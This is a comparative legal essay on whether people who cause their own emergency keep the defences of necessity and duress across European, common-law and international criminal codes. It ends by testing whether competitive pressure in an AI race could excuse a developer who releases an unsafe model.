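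The link is easier to make when the earlier conduct changes the person. A man who knows he becomes violent when drunk creates a particular risk to his wife by drinking. Sánchez Dafauce thinks the pointsman creates no such risk, since he is a stranger to both workers, but that he would if his own children were on the train. Max resembles the pointsman whose children are on the train. By leaving his jacket at home, he made it much more likely that he would become desperate enough to take somebody else's, so a conviction for negligent killing should be possible.

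Sánchez Dafauce also uses the argument to criticize German law. To decide whether people lose the excuse in section 35, Roxin asks whether the danger and the need to harm others were foreseeable, and whether the earlier conduct was socially acceptable or useful enough to justify the risk. Courts ask the same questions about negligence. If Max was negligent on the jetty but desperate once he was in the water, it would be more accurate to punish the negligence and excuse the killing.

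This argument is strong. The approach addresses the disproportion in the German rule better than a lower sentencing range does, because it also changes the offence the person is convicted of. It does not help where no negligence offence covers the harm, but such offences usually cover deaths and injuries.

### Justification, excuse or both

Lerman reports that most Spanish writers find both defences in article 20.5. The act is lawful if the person saves the greater interest, and unlawful but excused if the two interests are equal. Navarro Castillo quotes a Supreme Court judgment of July 2011 that makes the same distinction. The defendant had brought cocaine from Venezuela because of money troubles, and the judges rejected even a partial defence because they considered the drug trade a far greater harm than poverty.

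Others think article 20.5 is worded too uniformly to support the majority's division. Enrique Gimbernat, a Spanish criminal law scholar, treats every case under the article as a justification, even when the interests are equal. Roldán Barbero also criticises the division in *La naturaleza jurídica del estado de necesidad en el Código Penal Español*. On a third view, which Santiago Mir Puig held and Delictum shares, article 20.5 only justifies, and the excuse belongs in article 20.6, which exempts people who act out of "insuperable fear".

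On Gimbernat's view, Lena could not lawfully resist Max, which is a strong reason to reject that view in a case of life against life. The choice between the two readings also affects the self-caused danger rule. On Delictum's reading, taking a life or injuring an uninvolved person always counts as the greater harm, so article 20.5 cannot cover Max. He has to rely on article 20.6, which has no clause on provoked emergencies. So if he had planned to take Lena's jacket, the court would have to consider the plan when deciding whether his fear was insuperable.

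One objection to denying a *justification* to people who caused the danger is that others could then lawfully stop the rescue, as in the case of the careless arsonist. Sánchez Dafauce raises this objection against Roxin, using the example of a man who starts a fire so that he will have to break a valuable window to save his own life. He would rely on *actio illicita in causa* instead.

The Spanish clause is open to this objection whenever article 20.5 works as a justification. The clause applies a little less widely when someone is rescuing another person, because Spanish writers generally count only provocation by the rescuer. A passer-by who breaks down a door to save a suicidal man therefore keeps the full defence, even though the man caused the danger himself, but an arsonist who breaks a neighbour's door to save people from his own fire loses it.

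### Switzerland: no clause, but a graded sentence

Article 18 of the *Swiss Criminal Code* (1937), in the droit-bilingue.ch text, applies to a person who commits an offence to escape an immediate danger that they could not avert in another way. The outcome depends only on whether they could reasonably have been expected to give up the endangered interest. If so, the court must impose a reduced penalty; otherwise, they act without blame. The long list of interests includes honour and property.

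The English translation is slightly misleading because it says the person "does not commit an offence". The German text says only that the person does not act culpably, which leaves the act unlawful. Universität Zürich's lecture slides *StGB AT I Schuld Teil 4 (Unzumutbarkeit)* (2023) accordingly put article 18 under blame and reasonable expectation. Article 18 is an excuse, so Lena may resist.

Article 18 does not mention people who caused their own danger. A Swiss judge who thinks Max's carelessness should count against him must consider it when deciding what could be expected of him. This resembles the German professors' Alternative Draft, which the Bundestag did not follow. But the Swiss wording makes the demand on Max sound severe, because the interest he would have to give up is his life. A judge may find it easier to hold that a careless man should have borne a danger than that he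 should have given up his life.

The Swiss rule improves on section 35 in one respect, because it requires the judge to reduce the sentence of a person who caused the danger, which a German judge may refuse to do. But as worded, it also requires a reduction for someone who planned the whole emergency. A court could avoid this only by finding that the person had not really acted to escape a danger, and that finding would be false if, for example, the person was in fact drowning.

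### Italy and Portugal

Article 54 of the Italian Criminal Code exempts from punishment anyone who had to act to save themselves or someone else from a present danger of serious personal harm. The exemption applies only if they did not voluntarily cause the danger and could not otherwise avoid it, and if the act was proportionate to the danger. Most Italian lawyers classify this defence as a justification, though some regard it as an excuse when the act sacrifices one life to save another.

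The word "voluntarily" applies to causing the danger, not to the later offence. Someone who deliberately starts a fire therefore loses the defence even if they never meant to harm a neighbour while escaping. Italian lawyers disagree about whether someone who causes the danger carelessly also loses it. On a literal reading they do not, because only their conduct was voluntary, not the danger it caused. On a stricter reading, "voluntarily" excludes only pure accidents, so carelessness is enough to lose the defence and Max would be convicted.

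Article 52, on self-defence, has no similar wording. *The Contrived Causation of a Criminal Defense* examines both articles and asks what should happen when a person provokes an attack or creates a danger and then relies on the defence. It considers whether the reasoning about people who get drunk before a crime also applies here, and discusses abuse of rights and the criticisms of that approach. Abuse of rights seems a natural explanation for cases where the person schemes to use the defence as a tool, but it explains much less about someone who forgot a life jacket and never thought of using a defence.

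Portugal, like Germany, has separate provisions for necessity as a justification and as an excuse, but it attaches the self-caused danger rule to the justification rather than the excuse. Article 34 of the Portuguese Criminal Code makes an act lawful if it is a suitable way to avert a present danger and protects an interest clearly superior to the one it sacrifices. It must also be reasonable to impose the sacrifice on the victim. The person must not have voluntarily created the danger, unless they are protecting somebody else's interest.

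Portugal's exception resolves the case of Paul, who carelessly started a fire and broke a neighbour's window to phone for help for an elderly couple. Article 34 would let him break the window for their sake even if he had started the fire on purpose. Spain's clause has no such exception, which seems to be a defect. But the Portuguese exception doesn't cover someone who starts a fire and is himself about to burn, so Sánchez Dafauce's objection still applies in that case.

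The Portuguese excuse, in article 35, covers a danger to life, physical integrity, honour or liberty that the person could not remove in another way, if it was not reasonable in the circumstances to demand different conduct. If the danger is to other interests, the court may reduce the penalty or, exceptionally, impose none. The article has no clause on self-caused danger. Max could not use article 34, because his life does not clearly outweigh Lena's. He could plead article 35, and the court would decide whether his carelessness made it reasonable to demand more of him.

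### France and the Netherlands

French law leaves the question to judges. Article 122-7 of the Criminal Code exempts from criminal liability a person who faces a present or imminent danger to themselves, another person or property and does what is necessary to protect them, unless the means are out of proportion to the threat. French lawyers treat this as a justification. The article has no rule on earlier fault, but French courts have traditionally refused the defence to people whose own fault created the danger. Textbooks usually cite a 1958 decision of the Cour de cassation, known as *Lesage*, for this rule.

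That decision is older than article 122-7, which took effect in 1994, and the legislature did not write its condition into the new text. One can reasonably doubt whether judges should keep an unwritten condition that makes more people punishable. The condition also has the same drawback as Binding's old view in Germany, because it denies the justification to people who caused the danger merely through carelessness.

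The French rule on constraint, which is closer to an excuse, has a similar limit. In *Trémintin* (1921), a sailor missed his ship's departure because the police had locked him up for being drunk. He could not have been on board, but the Cour de cassation upheld his conviction for desertion because his own fault had led to the arrest. The court did not require him to have intended to miss the ship, so under such a rule a fault like getting drunk ashore can lead to a conviction for a much more serious offence.

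Article 40 of the Dutch criminal code exempts from punishment anyone driven to commit an offence by *overmacht*, or superior force. Dutch courts have developed two defences from this one sentence: a justification for people who chose the weightier of two conflicting duties or interests, and an excuse for people under pressure that nobody could reasonably expect them to resist. Under the doctrine of *culpa in causa* (fault in the cause), earlier blameworthy conduct can rule out either defence.

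The Dutch Supreme Court explained its approach to earlier conduct most clearly in a 2016 judgment on self-defence. A person who provokes an attack in order to fight may lose the defence, but knowingly going somewhere they could expect an aggressive reaction is not enough. If judges applied the same approach to other dangers, people who wanted the emergency could lose their defence, but many who merely risked it would not. Necessity is a different defence, however, and a court might be less generous to a person who harms a bystander than to one who harms an attacker.

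### Latin American variations

Latin American codes contain most of these solutions, and Lerman lists several of them. Bolivia's rule closely resembles Spain's. Colombia denies the excuse to people who caused the danger intentionally or carelessly. In Chile, the excuse depends on whether the person could reasonably have been expected to make the sacrifice. Paraguay has a similar test, but a court may still reduce the sentence of a defendant who fails it. Argentina had no detailed rule when Lerman wrote, but a draft code would have denied the excuse to people who deliberately provoked the danger.

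Lerman thinks it is obvious that merely causing the danger should not be enough to lose the excuse anywhere. A rule is needed because, without one, an uninvolved victim would have to bear the consequences of somebody else's misuse of freedom. On this account, the rule allocates losses between two people, so it should matter if the victim misused their freedom too.

Lerman tests the point with a case in which a passenger maliciously seizes the helm of a ship and runs it onto rocks. Everyone else escapes, leaving the passenger and the captain with a lifeboat that can carry only one of them. The captain pushes the passenger off the deck and gets away, and the passenger drowns. A captain ordinarily has to accept such dangers, but this victim had caused the danger deliberately. None of the clauses described here resolves the case, because each covers only the conduct or position of the person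 who pleads necessity. Lerman argues that legislation cannot settle the matter and that scholars have to work it out. Convicting the captain would seem harsh, since a duty to protect passengers is weakest towards one who wrecked the ship on purpose.

### The sailing case under each rule

The last column of the table assumes that Max forgot his jacket without noticing, capsized, and took Lena's, and that she drowned.

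| Rule | Type of defence | Fault that counts | What the fault must relate to | Consequence | Result for Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35 | Excuse | Disputed, but more than causation | The danger, and on some readings the need to harm others | Excuse may fail, sentence may be reduced | Probably no excuse |
| Austria before 1975 (Verbelen) | Excuse | Carelessness | The danger and the need to harm others | Excuse fails | No excuse |
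| Austria, section 10(2) | Excuse | Knowledge, without a recognised reason | The danger | Excuse fails | Excused |
| Spain, article 20.5 | Both, on the majority view | Intention | The emergency | Usually a partial defence | Excused, but perhaps guilty of negligent killing |
| Switzerland, article 18 | Excuse | None stated | Not applicable | Reduced sentence if he should have given up the interest | Excused or reduced sentence |
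| Italy, article 54 | Justification, on the usual view | Voluntary causing | The danger | Defence fails | Depends on whether carelessness is "voluntary" |
| Portugal, article 34 | Justification | Voluntary creation, unless protecting another | The danger | Defence fails | Not available, because the lives are equal |
| Portugal, article 35 | Excuse | None stated | Not applicable | Depends on what was reasonable to demand | Possibly excused |
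| France, article 122-7 and case law | Justification | Earlier fault | The danger | Defence fails | Probably convicted |
| Netherlands, article 40 and case law | Either | Earlier blameworthy conduct | The situation he ends up in | Defence may fail | Uncertain |
| Colombia, article 32(7) | Excuse | Intention or carelessness | The danger | Excuse fails | No excuse |

If Max notices on the jetty that he has no jacket and sails anyway, he loses the excuse under Austrian law. He keeps it under Spanish law, because he still hopes that the boat will stay upright. The two systems differ on whether knowingly taking a risk is closer to carelessness or to provoking the emergency. Austria's rule seems preferable. Someone who recognises a danger has a fair chance to avoid it, so it is reasonable to hold his choice against him, whereas someone who simply forgot his jacket never made that choice.

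But the Austrian rule allows no partial excuse. The sailor who noticed loses the excuse entirely while the sailor who forgot keeps it, even though both may have been equally frightened in the water. Spanish law is harsher only towards people who wanted the emergency, and even they can usually get a partial defence.

If Max leaves his jacket behind because he plans to take Lena's, his plan counts against him under nearly every rule with an express clause. In Spain he might get at most a partial defence. In Austria, Italy and Colombia he loses the defence completely, and in Germany the judge can refuse to reduce the sentence. The Swiss text still appears to entitle him to a reduction. A country that relies on reasonable expectation alone therefore needs another rule for people who plan the danger, even if it doesn't need one for people who cause it carelessly.

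## How duress in English and American law differs

Max, who capsized without a life jacket and took Lena's, would probably be guilty of murder in England even if a squall had torn off his own. Duress, the common-law defence for a person who commits a crime because of a threat of death or serious injury, does not cover murder, so an English court would have no reason to ask how careless he had been on the jetty. English judges have developed their rule on self-caused danger mainly in cases about burglars, drug couriers and debtors who had received threats.

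### Threats and other dangers

Duress traditionally requires a threat from another person. In *Brandford & Ors, R. v* (2016), the Court of Appeal repeated that English courts ask whether the defendant acted because he reasonably believed that someone would otherwise kill or seriously injure him, and whether a sober person of reasonable firmness, sharing his characteristics, would have refused. The German excuse also covers natural dangers such as floods, and it has no test of reasonable firmness.

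Since the late 1980s, English courts have also accepted duress of circumstances, which covers dangers from other sources. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, *Defences* (2018), the same two questions apply, and the defendant must have acted reasonably and proportionately. In *R v Martin*, a disqualified driver drove because his wife threatened to kill herself if he did not take her son to work. The court held that the jury should have considered the defence. English and German law therefore differ much less over which sources of danger count than the traditional definition of duress suggests.

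A defendant who relies on threats in England must show that the threatener demanded the crime in question. In *R v Cole*, a loan shark threatened a man and his girlfriend with serious violence unless he repaid a debt, and the man robbed several building societies to get the money. He could not rely on duress because the loan shark had not told him to commit a crime. German law has no such requirement. In the hashish case, the buyers did not tell the middlemen to abduct anyone, but the BGH still considered section 35 and rejected it only because the middlemen could have gone to the police.

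The contrast is stronger in the United States. The Model Penal Code, a model statute of 1962 that many states have partly adopted, limits duress to unlawful force by a person. *Excuse*, an encyclopedia article, compares two drivers who each run over a drunk to save their own lives, the first from an escaping prisoner and the second from a fall into an abyss. Duress excuses only the first. The Code's drafters explained that the law can still punish the prisoner for the first death, whereas nobody would answer for the second if that driver were excused too. The article finds this explanation not wholly satisfactory, and rightly, because having somebody else to punish does not make the first driver less to blame than the second.

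### A threatened person in German law

German law has had no separate defence of duress by threats since 1975, so a threatened person relies on section 34 or 35. English judges treat duress as an excuse, but German writers still disagree about whether a threatened person can be justified.

Bozbayindir (2011), in *Der Nötigungsnotstand im deutschen Recht mit einem Exkurs zum türkischen Recht*, reports that most writers allow only an excuse for a crime committed under threats, so that the victim can still resist. Kelker, one of these writers, adds that a natural danger leaves few ways out, so it puts only a few interests of other people at risk. Someone fleeing a fire may have to break a door, but is unlikely to need to forge a document. A person making threats can demand almost any crime, and if the law justified those crimes, bystanders would have to put up with almost anything.

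Their opponents answer that a threatened person deserves the same solidarity as anyone else in danger, because he is forced to side with the wrongdoer. Some would make an exception if he was legally responsible for becoming another person's tool. His prior fault would then remove the justification, even though section 34 has no clause on self-caused danger.

The dispute also affects the person who makes the threat. Under section 26 of the *Criminal Code*, a person is guilty of abetting only if the other person's act was unlawful. Bünemann and Hömpler, in *Nötigungsnotstand bei Gefahr für nichthöchstpersönliche Rechtsgüter*, describe the problem this creates for perjury, which only the witness can commit. If the law justified a witness who lied at gunpoint, the gunman would be guilty of making threats but not of any part in the perjury.

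Limiting threatened people to an excuse also has an awkward result. In an example from the same article, a kidnapper threatens to kill a stranger unless a man kills his enemy's canary. The man has no excuse under section 35, because the stranger is not close to him. If he cannot rely on section 34 either, he commits a crime by killing a bird to save a human life. Bünemann and Hömpler would extend section 35 to such cases. It seems simpler to justify him. The middle position in the German debate could allow this if it did not require the danger to threaten the man himself.

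When Bünemann and Hömpler wrote in 2010, the highest courts had not settled the matter under the new law. A Berlin court had treated threats as an excuse under section 35, but a Düsseldorf court had held that a driver could be justified in speeding because someone threatened him with violence. The speeding fell under the statute on regulatory offences, which has no provision on excusing necessity, so the judges could not have excused him instead.

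### Which harms and which offences

English law is stricter than German law about which threats can excuse a crime. The threat must be of death or serious physical injury, and the Court of Appeal has said, provisionally, that a threat of false imprisonment is not enough by itself. Germany's section 35 also covers threats to liberty, so a woman whose captor will keep her in a cellar unless she forges a cheque could have an excuse in Germany but probably not in England. Neither country's excuse covers threats to property.

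The Model Penal Code excuses a defendant coerced by unlawful force, or the threat of it, against any person if someone of reasonable firmness could not have resisted. The threat need not be of death or serious injury. When the threat is to someone other than the defendant, German law requires that person to be a relative or someone else close to the defendant. English law requires them to be immediate family or someone for whose safety the defendant would reasonably feel responsible.

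The sharpest difference concerns killing. In England duress is no defence to murder, attempted murder or treason involving the sovereign's death, and it does not protect someone who only helps a murderer. It is a defence to conspiracy to murder, so a man who agrees at gunpoint to take part in a killing can plead duress, but he loses the defence if he goes on to attempt the killing.

The usual argument for excluding murder from the duress defence is that a person ought to die rather than kill someone innocent. That may be right as a moral ideal, but it does not follow that the state should punish everyone who falls short of it. The Model Penal Code has no exclusion for murder. According to its official commentary, quoted in *§ 23.08. Model Penal Code*, a treatise chapter published by vLex, the law is hypocritical if it imposes a standard that judges would not affirm they could and should meet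 themselves. Germany's Section 35 likewise excludes no offence, though the harm must not be out of all proportion to the danger.

### Earlier conduct

The leading English decision is *R v Hasan (Aytach)* (2005), from the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. The defendant had worked as a driver and minder for a woman who ran an escort agency. He said that her boyfriend, who had boasted to him of several murders, ambushed him and ordered him to burgle a house, threatening to harm him and his family if he refused. The court held that a person who voluntarily associates with criminals loses the defence of duress if they foresaw, or ought reasonably to have foreseen, the risk of being compelled by threats of violence. They need not have foreseen being forced to commit crimes.

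The last point resembles the German disagreement about whether Max must have foreseen only the danger or also the need to harm somebody else. English judges had disagreed about this too, and the Lords overruled an earlier decision that required a defendant to have foreseen both. They wanted to discourage people from associating with known criminals, which is a reasonable aim but has little to do with how much blame a frightened person deserves.

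It also makes the English rule poorly suited to violent relationships. A woman who stays with a violent criminal may well foresee that he will use threats to make her do things. Baroness Hale, one of the five judges in *Hasan*, did not think the limit was meant for battered wives. The BGH had taken a similar view of section 35 two years earlier, holding that a woman did not cause the danger by staying with her husband.

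Under section 2.09(2) of the Model Penal Code, a person who recklessly entered a situation in which duress was probable loses the defence, while a person who did so negligently loses it only for offences that require only negligence. The statute in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Duress* is nearly identical. The New York State Senate's *Duress* is more lenient and removes the defence only if the person entered the situation intentionally or recklessly.

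Under the Code, a defendant loses the defence only if duress was also probable, whereas under *Hasan* a risk is enough. A man who takes one job from a gang might foresee a small risk of threats without thinking them likely, and he could then lose the defence in England but keep it in Hawaii.

None of these rules was written for someone like Max. He associated with nobody, so the *Hasan* formula does not describe what he did wrong, and a court would have to adapt it if he had only injured Lena and pleaded duress of circumstances. The German word "caused" has the advantage of covering both a sailor and a gang member, though it leaves more for judges to decide.

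### All or nothing, and the exceptions

German courts can reduce the sentence of a person who loses the excuse because they caused the danger. English law has no comparable rule for duress. A defendant is acquitted if the defence succeeds and guilty of the full offence if it fails. Judges can still consider the pressure when sentencing, but murder carries a mandatory life sentence, so in murder cases they can only adjust the minimum term.

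Like some civil-law systems, the Model Penal Code grades the result. It does so through its rule on negligence. If a man negligently gets involved with a violent gang that then forces him to kill someone, he has a defence to murder, because negligence is not enough for murder. He can still be guilty of negligent homicide. This is close to what Sánchez Dafauce recommends for careless people in Spain and Germany.

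The grading stops at recklessness. If the man had been reckless about the gang, he would lose the defence even to a charge of murder, although that kind of recklessness would not normally make anyone guilty of murder. The Code's separate defence of choosing the lesser evil is more consistent. As the vLex chapter notes, a person who recklessly caused the emergency can still use that defence. They lose it for offences that require only recklessness, but not for those that require intention.

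In New Jersey, duress can reduce murder to manslaughter but cannot lead to an acquittal, according to a model jury direction from the New Jersey Courts. In Austria, a civil-law country, the excuse of necessity fails completely when a person knowingly exposed themselves to the danger.

### The Rome Statute

The Rome Statute of 1998, which set up the International Criminal Court, combines elements of both traditions. Article 31(1)(d) covers a person who acts because of a threat of imminent death, or of continuing or imminent serious bodily harm, to themselves or someone else. The threat may come from other people or from circumstances beyond the person's control. The person must act necessarily and reasonably, and must not intend to cause a greater harm than the one they want to avoid.

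The duress defence in article 31 of the Rome Statute takes its name and its requirement of a serious threat from the common law. It is closer to German law in covering threats from a wide range of sources and in making no exception for murder. Its comparison of harms resembles the one in justifying necessity, except that it concerns the harm the person intended and allows the two harms to be equal. The article's opening words, reprinted in the University of Nottingham's *Necessity*, provide only that the person "shall not be criminally responsible", which leaves open whether the act is lawful.

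The decision to include killing was controversial. In 1997, the appeals judges of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had ruled three to two that duress could lower the sentence of a soldier who killed innocent people but could not fully excuse him. The defendant, Dražen Erdemović, had taken part in the shootings after the fall of Srebrenica and said he would have been shot if he had refused.

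The phrase "beyond that person's control" can work as a rule on self-caused danger, but grammatically it applies only to circumstances, not to threats from people. The rule would therefore not cover a fighter who chose to join a brutal militia and then received death threats from his commander. Judges might still find that he had not acted reasonably, though "reasonably" describes his response to the threat, not his decision to join.

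| | Germany, section 35 | England | Model Penal Code, section 2.09 | Rome Statute, article 31(1)(d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the danger | Any | A person, or circumstances | A person | A person, or circumstances beyond control |
| Harm | To life, limb or liberty | Death or serious injury | Unlawful force | Death or serious bodily harm |
| Excluded offences | None | Murder, attempted murder, some treason | None | None |
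| Earlier conduct that counts | Causing the danger, but writers dispute the fault required | Associating with criminals despite a foreseeable risk of compulsion | Recklessness, and sometimes negligence | No express rule for threats by people |
| Effect | Excuse may fail, sentence may be reduced | Defence fails | Defence fails, or fails only for negligence offences | No graded rule, but duress can lower the sentence |

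### A borrower who has to carry drugs

Nadia borrows 3,000 euros from a man known locally for breaking debtors' arms, and she can't repay him. One evening he and two friends take her phone, put her in a car with a parcel of cocaine, and say they will break her arms that night unless she delivers it to a flat an hour away. They follow her there, and she delivers the parcel.

She meets the basic conditions in both countries because the threatened injury is serious, it would follow at once, and she had no chance to call for help. If the lender had given her a week, she would probably lose in both. The BGH would expect her to go to the police, and English courts require a threat that the defendant expects the other person to carry out immediately or almost immediately.

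English courts have denied the defence of duress to debtors who committed crimes under threat. In *Regina v Heath* (1999), a man who owed money to a drug supplier collected a consignment of drugs because he was threatened. He lost the defence because he had voluntarily put himself in that position. According to an earlier ruling in his case, the supplier had sold the debt to a third party, who made the threats. In *Regina v Harmer* (2001), another debtor argued that he had not foreseen having to commit crimes, but the judges held that this made no difference.

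Arguing that she borrowed money and never bought drugs is unlikely to help Nadia. *Criminal law* (2008), a New Law Journal digest, quotes the ruling in *R v Ali* that the foreseeable risk of violent compulsion matters, not the threatener's line of business. Since she ought to have known how this man treated debtors, an English court would probably convict her of the full drug offence.

In Germany, she might try section 34 first, but most writers would reject it because she acted under a threat. Under section 35, a court would have to decide whether she had caused the danger. Bozbayindir thinks the statute's examples will very rarely apply to people acting under threats, but a loan from a violent lender looks like a plausible case. If the test is whether she had sufficient reason to enter the situation, borrowing to stop her children from being evicted might pass, but borrowing to gamble would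 not. On Hefendehl's view, she would lose the excuse only if she could also have foreseen that she would have to encroach on other people's interests. If she loses the excuse, the court may still reduce her sentence. Austrian judges have been stricter with couriers, but mostly with those who had chosen to join the drug trade.

The result under the Model Penal Code depends on what she knew. If she consciously ignored a serious risk that duress was probable, she has no defence. If she merely failed to learn of the lender's reputation, she was negligent at most, and she keeps the defence because drug trafficking normally requires knowledge. The English rule seems too harsh on her in that case. It treats a desperate tenant who asked too few questions like someone who joined a gang, and a judge can take the difference into account only at sentencing.

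England has a separate defence that may help some borrowers. Section 45 of the Modern Slavery Act 2015, which the Court of Appeal set out in *Charlotte Finch v R* (2026), covers adults who offend because slavery or trafficking compels them to, if a reasonable person in their situation would have no realistic alternative. The defence excludes a list of serious offences but has no clause on voluntary association. It probably would not cover Nadia after one frightening evening, but it might if the lender had kept her working off the debt for months.

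If Nadia's boyfriend had taken out the loan instead, and she carried the parcel to protect him, she would keep the excuse on the prevailing German view, because he caused the danger and she did not. In *Brandford*, which had similar facts, a young woman hid 121 wraps of crack cocaine and heroin in her body after her boyfriend told her that his life depended on it. The trial judge refused to let the jury consider duress, partly for fear that dealers would trick their girlfriends into carrying drugs. On appeal, the prosecution argued that she had voluntarily associated with the crime by buying latex gloves and watching him pack the drugs. That argument at least concerned her own conduct, but it is weak if she bought the gloves only because she already believed he was in danger.

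## Whether competitive pressure on an AI developer could count as a danger

In an AI race, developers move faster or take more risks because they expect their rivals to do so. They often say they cannot safely hold back while others carry on, which sounds like a plea of necessity. A German court would have to find that they faced a present danger to life, limb or liberty and had no other way to avert it before it asked whether they had caused the danger themselves.

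Section 35 would also need an offence to excuse, because building a powerful AI model quickly is not a crime in itself. Suppose Clara runs a company that develops AI models. Her staff warn her that users could easily get round a new model's safeguards and get its help in making a deadly pathogen. A competitor is about to release a similar model, so she releases hers anyway. Somebody uses it to make a pathogen, and several people die. Assume that she is guilty of negligent killing unless the competition excuses her.

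### What developers have said

Clara could plead that her company would have lost the market, that a less careful rival would have built the model first, or that a hostile state would have got it first. Each plea has some basis in what developers said in 2025 and 2026, though developers tend not to distinguish between the three.

Developers seldom cite lost business as a reason for taking risks, but they do mention it as a cost of avoiding them. In November 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, proposed shared safety standards for the industry. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of the proposal, reports the company's argument that a developer who holds back alone can fall behind competitors, and its view that its own recent pause in training put it at a competitive disadvantage. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for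 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reported in September that Altman expected the company's shift towards safety to involve some sacrifice but thought it worthwhile.

**"A less careful rival would build it first."** Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026) contains the fullest version of this plea. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had previously committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. Since version 3.0 (February 2026), it has separated the safeguards it expects to achieve regardless of its rivals from more ambitious industry-wide recommendations, which it will not commit to following alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would determine how fast the field moved, and the careful ones would no longer be in a position to do safety research.

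In an appendix, Anthropic makes some promises about models that could replace all of its researchers or would dramatically speed up AI progress. These promises depend on competitors. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models are careful, it will delay until it matches their level of care. Anthropic does not promise to delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation the plea is about, but it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

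OpenAI has a shorter clause on the same subject in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025), which sets out how the company handles AI capabilities that could cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

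**"A hostile state would get it first."** In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman write that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems because their security depends on it. They do not claim that a hostile state will win unless OpenAI hurries, but anyone making that claim would start from this premise. Anthropic similarly counts AI research done by AI among the developments that could rapidly upset the global balance of power.

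### Lost business

The first plea fails under section 35. The outline by Kunovic and colleagues treats that section's list of life, limb and liberty as exhaustive, so even certain bankruptcy would not count. Austria's excuse covers more interests, but its Supreme Court has held that fear of dismissal is not enough, and a founder's fear for a company should probably count for no more than an employee's fear for a job. Section 34 protects property, but it would not help Clara either, because her sales do not substantially outweigh the lives of the people who died.

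If Clara replies that a bankrupt company cannot do safety research, so more people would eventually die, she is relying on the danger that careless rivals might cause harm. Losing the market is only one step toward that harm.

### A danger that threatens everybody

The second plea does concern life if the rival's model could help someone kill people. The obvious objection is that humanity is not a "close person" under section 35.

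Clara can reply that a pandemic that threatens everyone also threatens her and her two children. Section 35 does not require the danger to threaten only them. Her argument would be good if she knew that a rival's model was about to release a disease on her own city. Usually it would fail, because the excuse rests on overwhelming pressure, and a small share in a risk spread over billions of people seldom puts anyone under such pressure. Clara must also have acted to protect her children, which she did not do if she would have released the model on the same day without having any. A court could add, under the general clause on reasonable expectation, that people must bear a danger they share with everyone else and not pass it on to strangers.

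Clara also has to show that releasing her model could avert the danger. When Max, the sailor who capsized, took Lena's life jacket, it kept him afloat. Clara's release leaves her rival's dangerous model in the world and adds a second one. Anthropic argues less directly that a developer at the front of the field can do safety research and advance the public benefit, which it could not do from behind. That may well be true over several years, but it supports staying in business much more than it supports releasing a particular model with weak safeguards. A developer could stay near the front and still hold back one release until its staff had fixed the problem.

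The danger must also be present. Anthropic's own policy counts against the plea, because Anthropic acknowledges there that the situation in which careful developers fall behind careless ones "has not yet arisen". Anthropic considers that situation likely enough to prepare for, which is sensible, but it is not what German lawyers mean by a present danger.

A defender of the plea could argue that the BGH's test depends on when protective steps must begin rather than when the harm will come. Training a model takes a long time, so a company that waits until its rival has finished may act too late. This is a fair reading of the rule, and it would help a developer who knew that a competitor was about to release a particular model with a particular flaw. It would be much less help to a developer who only expected that somebody would be careless. The BGH also requires facts that make harm probable.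 The woman who shot her husband could point to years of beatings, but nobody has comparable evidence about what an unnamed company will do with a model it has not yet built.

### Protecting the country

The third plea fits section 34 better than section 35, because a person may rely on section 34 to protect anybody. According to Hefendehl, the prevailing view extends section 34 to interests that belong to the whole public, such as trust in the safety of money. Any member of society may defend such an interest because it is partly their own, but help from the state will normally take priority.

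The Bavarian Supreme Court (BayObLG) also said in *Rechtfertigender Notstand* (6 August 2024) that Section 34 does not justify an act if the person could have obtained official help in time. The section also normally does not apply if the law reserves the conflict for a special procedure or a particular institution.

National defence is one of the clearest examples of a reserved matter. If Clara believes that a hostile state will soon have a dangerous model, she can tell her government, which can weigh the threat against the risk to its own citizens. She has no authority to decide alone that some citizens should bear the risk of her model for the sake of the rest. The plea is therefore strongest when a government has made that decision, and a company that merely cites national security has not shown that a government made it.

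### Going to the authorities first

The priority of official help matters just as much under section 35. BGH (2023), a judgment of 14 December 2023 (3 StR 185/23), concerned a man with experience of growing cannabis who had advised the operators of a plantation in order to work off his brother-in-law's debts. One of the operators had said that the brother-in-law would be shot in the knee if the debts were not settled. The regional court in Wuppertal found that the man took this threat seriously and was entitled to, but it convicted him of aiding drug dealing without considering section 35.

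Federal prosecutors thought this was a legal error, but the BGH upheld the conviction. Official help counts as another way out if a person can get it in time, and as a rule they must seek it first. The man could easily have reported the threat and waited for the authorities to deal with it, particularly as nobody expected an immediate attack. The trial court therefore had no reason to examine the excuse.

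The man had a much stronger plea than Clara. Someone he knew had made a specific threat to seriously injure a relative of his, and he had not run up the debts. If he had to go to the police, a developer who fears a careless competitor should at least have to go to a regulator.

The American government has shown that it can act on such a warning. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by the law and national security publication Lawfare, describes its powers. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to the most capable models, and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. But in the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially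 limited the release of one of its models at the government's request. A government that can keep a model off the market for weeks could also stop a careless American rival, so Clara would find it hard to claim that nobody could help. However, the legal basis of these interventions is unsettled, and she could not have been sure that officials would use their powers against her rival.

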